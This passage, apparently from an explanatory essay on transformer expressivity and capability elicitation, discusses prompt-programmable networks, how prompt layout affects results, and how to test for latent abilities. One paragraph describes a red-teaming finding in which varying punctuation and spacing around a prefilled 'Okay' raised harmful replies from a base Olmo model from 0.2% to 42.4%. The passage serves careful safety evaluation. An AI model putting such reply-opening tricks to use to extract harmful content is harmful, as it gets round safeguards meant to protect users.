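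Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program, which the network carries out one instruction at a time, writing the intermediate results as tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction works in much the same way but uses a new network for each machine, whereas here only the prompt changes.

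Both results can hold because they concern different things. The formula by Petrov and colleagues applies to one attention head whose other inputs stay fixed. In a deeper network, the prefix changes the vectors at later positions in the first layer, so the queries and keys in the next layer change too. More importantly, the network that Qiu and colleagues constructed doesn't need a new attention pattern, because its weights already contain a general one that finds the current instruction in the prompt and fetches the data it refers to. Similarly, a computer can run different programs without changing its circuits, though a pocket calculator also has fixed circuits and can't run arbitrary programs. What a prompt can do depends on whether the model's weights are more like the computer's circuits or the calculator's.

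Pretraining may not produce such weights, though models' success on invented rules suggests that they are partly programmable. But the lookup circuit Gao and Gao traced could not attach labels to distinctions the network did not already compute, such as whether a number was odd or even.

### Testing for an ability

Success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. If a model solves a set of problems that it could not have guessed or memorised, and the prompt did not contain the solutions, it has the ability. If it fails, the reason may be the prompt. Suppose an ability is as likely to be present as absent, and a given prompt would bring it out 30% of the time if it were present. One failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 41%. Ten failures would lower it to 3%, but only if the prompts failed for independent reasons, and ten rewordings of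 one instruction would probably fail for the same reason.

Small differences in how a problem is presented can decide whether a model solves it. Ai2's *StateBench* (2026), which tests how well models keep track of changes in long documents, includes the same problems in several layouts. Small experimental models solved nearly all the problems when the layout resembled a standard retrieval test, but did little better than guessing when it resembled edits to a spreadsheet.

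This also matters for safety tests. When Wang and colleagues gave the base version of Olmo unsafe requests, 0.2% of its replies contained harmful content if they opened with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". With different punctuation and spacing around "Okay", 42.4% did. A tester who tried only the first opening would have badly underestimated what the model could be made to do.

A more careful test varies the layout and the opening of the reply, includes demonstrations and lets the model write out its steps. If the model still fails, fine-tuning it on a small number of examples can reveal abilities that prompting did not. Fine-tuning can also teach new abilities, so the amount of data matters. An ability was probably latent if it appears after a few dozen examples, but probably not if it takes 50,000, as predicting the random network does.
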